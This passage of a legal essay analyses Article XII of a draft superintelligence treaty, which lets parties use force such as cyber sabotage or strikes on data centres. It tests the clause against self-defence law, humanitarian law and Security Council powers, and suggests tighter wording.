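
The change to amendments should worry any third country thinking of joining, because the United States and China could later rewrite the clause on force without that country's agreement.

### When a party may act

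Article XII invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter and claims that the scale and speed of the threat may require states to act before a superintelligence exists. The Chatham House principles also let a state act early, but only if an armed attack is imminent. Article XII instead lets a party act on "credible evidence" that someone is conducting, or imminently intends to conduct, activities aimed at superintelligence. A company about to start the first of several training runs could fit that description years before any of its systems could hurt anyone. Force at that stage would be preventive, which Wilmshurst rules out.

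The word "aimed" narrows this very little, because Article II of the draft requires parties to assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. State A would therefore have to prove the size of the run, but not that the result would be dangerous.

That rule is sensible between parties because they would have agreed to the limit in advance, much as drivers accept a speed limit that applies even on an empty road. It would not help State A against a country outside the agreement, which never accepted the limit. A court would still want evidence of an armed attack.

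Each party would also judge the evidence for itself. The Executive Council may recommend protective force, but parties don't have to wait for it to do so. Evidence could be "credible" without being strong enough to convince Greenwood's detached bystander.

### What must come before force

Except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", a party must first take other steps, such as:

- trade restrictions or economic sanctions;
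- restrictions on assets;
- visa bans;
- an appeal to the UN Security Council.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes this as a duty to refrain from force except in emergencies or after exhausting the alternatives. The article's text is weaker because it requires only that these steps come before force. A government could cancel visas, launch missiles four days later, and still follow the required order. It would fail the necessity test, however, if another measure was practical and likely to work. The list also omits the quickest measure, asking for a pause.

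Other articles partly make up for this when the suspect is a party. Under Article IV, the technical body can order a pause in a supervised run. Articles X and XI set out a procedure with deadlines:

1. A worried party notifies the suspected one, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and provide an explanation within 5 days.
2. If this does not settle the matter, the worried party may ask the Executive Council to rule on it or to approve an inspection.
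3. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's call. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the explanation. Scher and colleagues cut this to five because AI develops quickly, and they hope the timetable is fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before they use force. The explanation and the inspectors' access would take six days at most. If a run had two weeks left, State A could use both and still have a week to strike, provided the Council acted promptly. If it struck without trying them, it would have difficulty showing that force was its last resort.

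The procedure has several weaknesses. The Council has no deadline for its decision, and the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. A day's notice is enough time to copy the model weights elsewhere over a network, which searching vehicles would not prevent.

The exception for emergencies has a parallel in general law, which excuses a state from measures that would take too long but still requires it to try quick ones, such as a telephone call. "Time-sensitive" could describe almost any training run, since every run ends. But a court could read Article XII the same way as general law, because the article separately requires all protective force to be necessary.

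### What the force may do

The permitted measures include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and disabling facilities "directly enabling AI development". Article XII does not rank them, whereas general law would require State A to choose hacking over bombing if hacking was likely to work. A power plant built for one data center probably enables AI development directly, and a chip factory might too, however remote its link to the run.

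Force under Article XII must be proportionate "to prevent such activities". This limits force to what is needed for prevention, but the article does not mention weighing the harm force causes against the harm it prevents. Suppose State A could stop a harmless but unauthorized run only with a strike that risked nuclear war. Article XII might permit that strike, although Principle 5 of the Chatham House principles would not.

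The draft is stricter about aims. It limits force to preventing superintelligence and forbids parties to use it as a pretext for regime change, taking territory or resources, or broader military objectives. This is clearer than the general law, since the lawyers who answered the Chatham House questionnaire did not all rule out regime change. The word "pretext" still leaves a gap, because a government might sincerely believe that only new rulers in State B would stop the project. The draft also bans only permanent occupation.

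The draft clause protects civilians less than the law requires. Parties must minimize collateral harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". "Wherever practical" comes close to the *jus in bello* duty to take all feasible precautions, which also allows for military needs. But mission requirements cannot override the ban on attacking civilians and civilian objects, or the *jus in bello* rule of proportionality. Under the draft's wording alone, a commander could decide that the mission required destroying a cloud facility used by hospitals, and then minimize only the remaining harm.

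Parties could not use that wording to escape their other duties. Principle 7 of the Chatham House principles requires any military action to comply with international humanitarian law, and a state that signed the draft would remain bound by the Geneva Conventions. Officers might still mistakenly take the treaty as their guide because it deals specifically with AI.

### Reporting the force and ending it

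Principle 7 also requires a state to report its defensive measures to the Security Council immediately, as Article 51 does. Under Article XII, the attacking state must issue a public statement when it begins using force or "as soon as security permits". In the statement, the state must explain the purpose of the force, identify the activities and assets targeted, give the conditions for stopping, and promise to stop once those conditions are met.

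This statement is more informative than an Article 51 report has to be, since the Charter does not prescribe that report's contents. A government that states its stopping conditions on the first day will find it harder to enlarge its aims later. But Article XII does not require the attacker to publish its evidence or explain why milder measures would have failed. A party would also still have to report to the Security Council, without waiting until security permits.

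The force must end without delay if any of three things happens:

- the coalition certifies that the dangerous activities have ceased;
- someone verifies that the host has surrendered the chips or other key assets, or that they have been destroyed;
- the attacking state itself decides that the threat has abated.

Under general law, a state must stop once it has averted the attack, whether or not anyone has certified this. If State A learned from its own satellites and spies that the run was over, it could not keep bombing while it waited for a certificate. A certificate might never come, because either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The United States, for example, could block the finding that would end its own campaign.

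The surrender of chips may also have to come with safeguards against restricted research. Preventing research is a much larger aim than stopping one training run, and pursuing it could prolong the use of force or lead to repeated strikes.

Article XII does not provide for the Security Council to end the use of force, but Article 51 still allows it to. If the Council sent inspectors who secured State B's data center, State A would have to stop using force even if the coalition disagreed. The Council could also authorize force against a latent threat, which the coalition cannot do.

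### Review by the United States and China

After any protective action, the Executive Council reviews whether it was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it was not, the Council can call for sanctions on the offender or require it to give up AI hardware. These penalties are serious for a smaller party but would hardly restrain the United States or China, because the Council could not condemn either country without that country's own vote.

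The Security Council has the same weakness, but the Charter reduces it slightly. Under Article 27, a state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. The November draft has no such rule. If the United States bombed a data center in China, both members would be judging their own dispute, and neither could win a ruling. The September version was better in this respect, because the other 14 members could have outvoted the attacker.

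Some political restraint would remain. China could complain under Article XI, which expressly covers misuse of protective force, or give notice of withdrawal. Since the agreement could not survive the loss of either power, the threat of withdrawal might be a stronger restraint than a formal review. Neither Article XI nor Article XII gives the International Court of Justice a role.

### What a treaty can change

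A state may consent to the use of force on its own territory, and some have done so in advance. The African Union's founding treaty allows the Union to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity if the Union's Assembly decides to. A 1960 treaty allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to take action to restore the constitutional order in Cyprus. Turkey cited that treaty when it invaded in 1974, and lawyers still dispute whether the treaty allowed force. Article XII is closer to the Cyprus treaty because it lets each party decide alone when to act.

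Consent covers only what the host agreed to. If State B had joined the agreement, a strike that broke the conditions of Article XII would need another justification. It is also unclear whether a promise in an earlier treaty is enough if State B's government objects on the day of the attack. The Congolese government was able to withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops in 1998 without much formality, but it had not signed a treaty with a fixed notice period.

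Under Article XII, parties also promise not to answer a qualifying strike with reprisals or sanctions. Escalation is usually the greatest harm a strike risks, so this promise would make force easier to justify if the host state could be trusted to keep it. But a government whose data center had been struck might well decide that the strike did not qualify.

The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022) treat a treaty as void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot change by agreement. Their list of such norms includes the ban on aggression and the basic rules of humanitarian law. Herbert notes that whether the ban on force short of aggression has the same status is a separate question. A narrow strike with the host's genuine consent would probably be valid, since the force would not be used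 against the host's will. But Article XII also declares that qualifying strikes are not aggression, and parties cannot avoid a peremptory norm by renaming what it forbids.

If Article XII permitted force that a peremptory norm of international law prohibits, the whole treaty would be void under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, including its inspections and chip limits. A court would therefore have good reason to read the article as permitting only what general law permits.

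Article 103 of the United Nations Charter resolves less extreme conflicts between obligations by giving members' Charter duties priority over their duties under any other agreement. If the Security Council imposed sanctions on an attacker, parties would have to apply them despite their promise in Article XII. Under Article 53, even regional organizations need the Security Council's authorization for enforcement action, so a coalition led by two rival powers could hardly claim to be exempt.

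This consent does not extend to states outside the agreement. Article XII is written to cover non-parties, and under Article XV a state that withdraws "remains subject to Protective Actions". State A would still have only its existing rights under general international law against either kind of state. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea, which had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty before its 2006 nuclear test. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, using powers that the coalition lacks. The paper's other precedents include the June 2025 strikes on Iran, whose legality is disputed.

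The rules on withdrawal are more useful than the claimed right to use force after a state withdraws. A departing state must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable before it leaves. A state that left without doing either would breach a duty it accepted while still a party. Other parties could then respond with countermeasures, which were not clearly available against State B when no treaty restricted its AI work.

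The agreement would contribute to the necessity test mainly by giving states more measures to try before force and by making a refusal to cooperate easier to prove. A party that turned inspectors away would be breaking a definite promise, and State A could cite the refusal as evidence. The agreement could therefore make a strike less likely to be needed, and easier to justify if all these measures failed.

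### Whether to write the clause at all

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated, but they give two reasons for stating it. First, deterrence is central to their plan, and they think it works better if everyone knows what may follow a violation. This matters most with governments that see superintelligence as a prize and do not fear it. Second, an explicit clause lets the drafters set conditions on force that governments might use anyway. MIRI adds that the agreement as a whole is meant to prevent military conflict by offering workable alternatives.

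The argument about conditions is better. If frightened governments are going to consider bombing data centers, it helps if they have already agreed on a complaints procedure, a public statement and a ban on annexation.

Deterrence is harder to defend as a reason for the clause. State A does not need Article XII to authorize a strike on a non-party that would be lawful self-defense, and Article XII cannot make an unlawful strike lawful. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that threatening unlawful force is also illegal. An explicit clause might mislead governments into thinking they had a right they lacked. It could also discourage countries from joining, particularly those that expect to be targets and will have no seat on the Council.

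A clause could keep most of the benefits without these problems. It could state that nothing in the agreement enlarges the right to use force under the Charter, and that *jus in bello* applies in full. It could require a party to request a pause before striking unless it had solid evidence that a warning would make the danger worse. It could also bar the attacking state from voting on the review of its own strike and require that state to send its statement to the Security Council at once. Washington and Beijing would probably resist the voting rule most, since it is the one that would restrain them.
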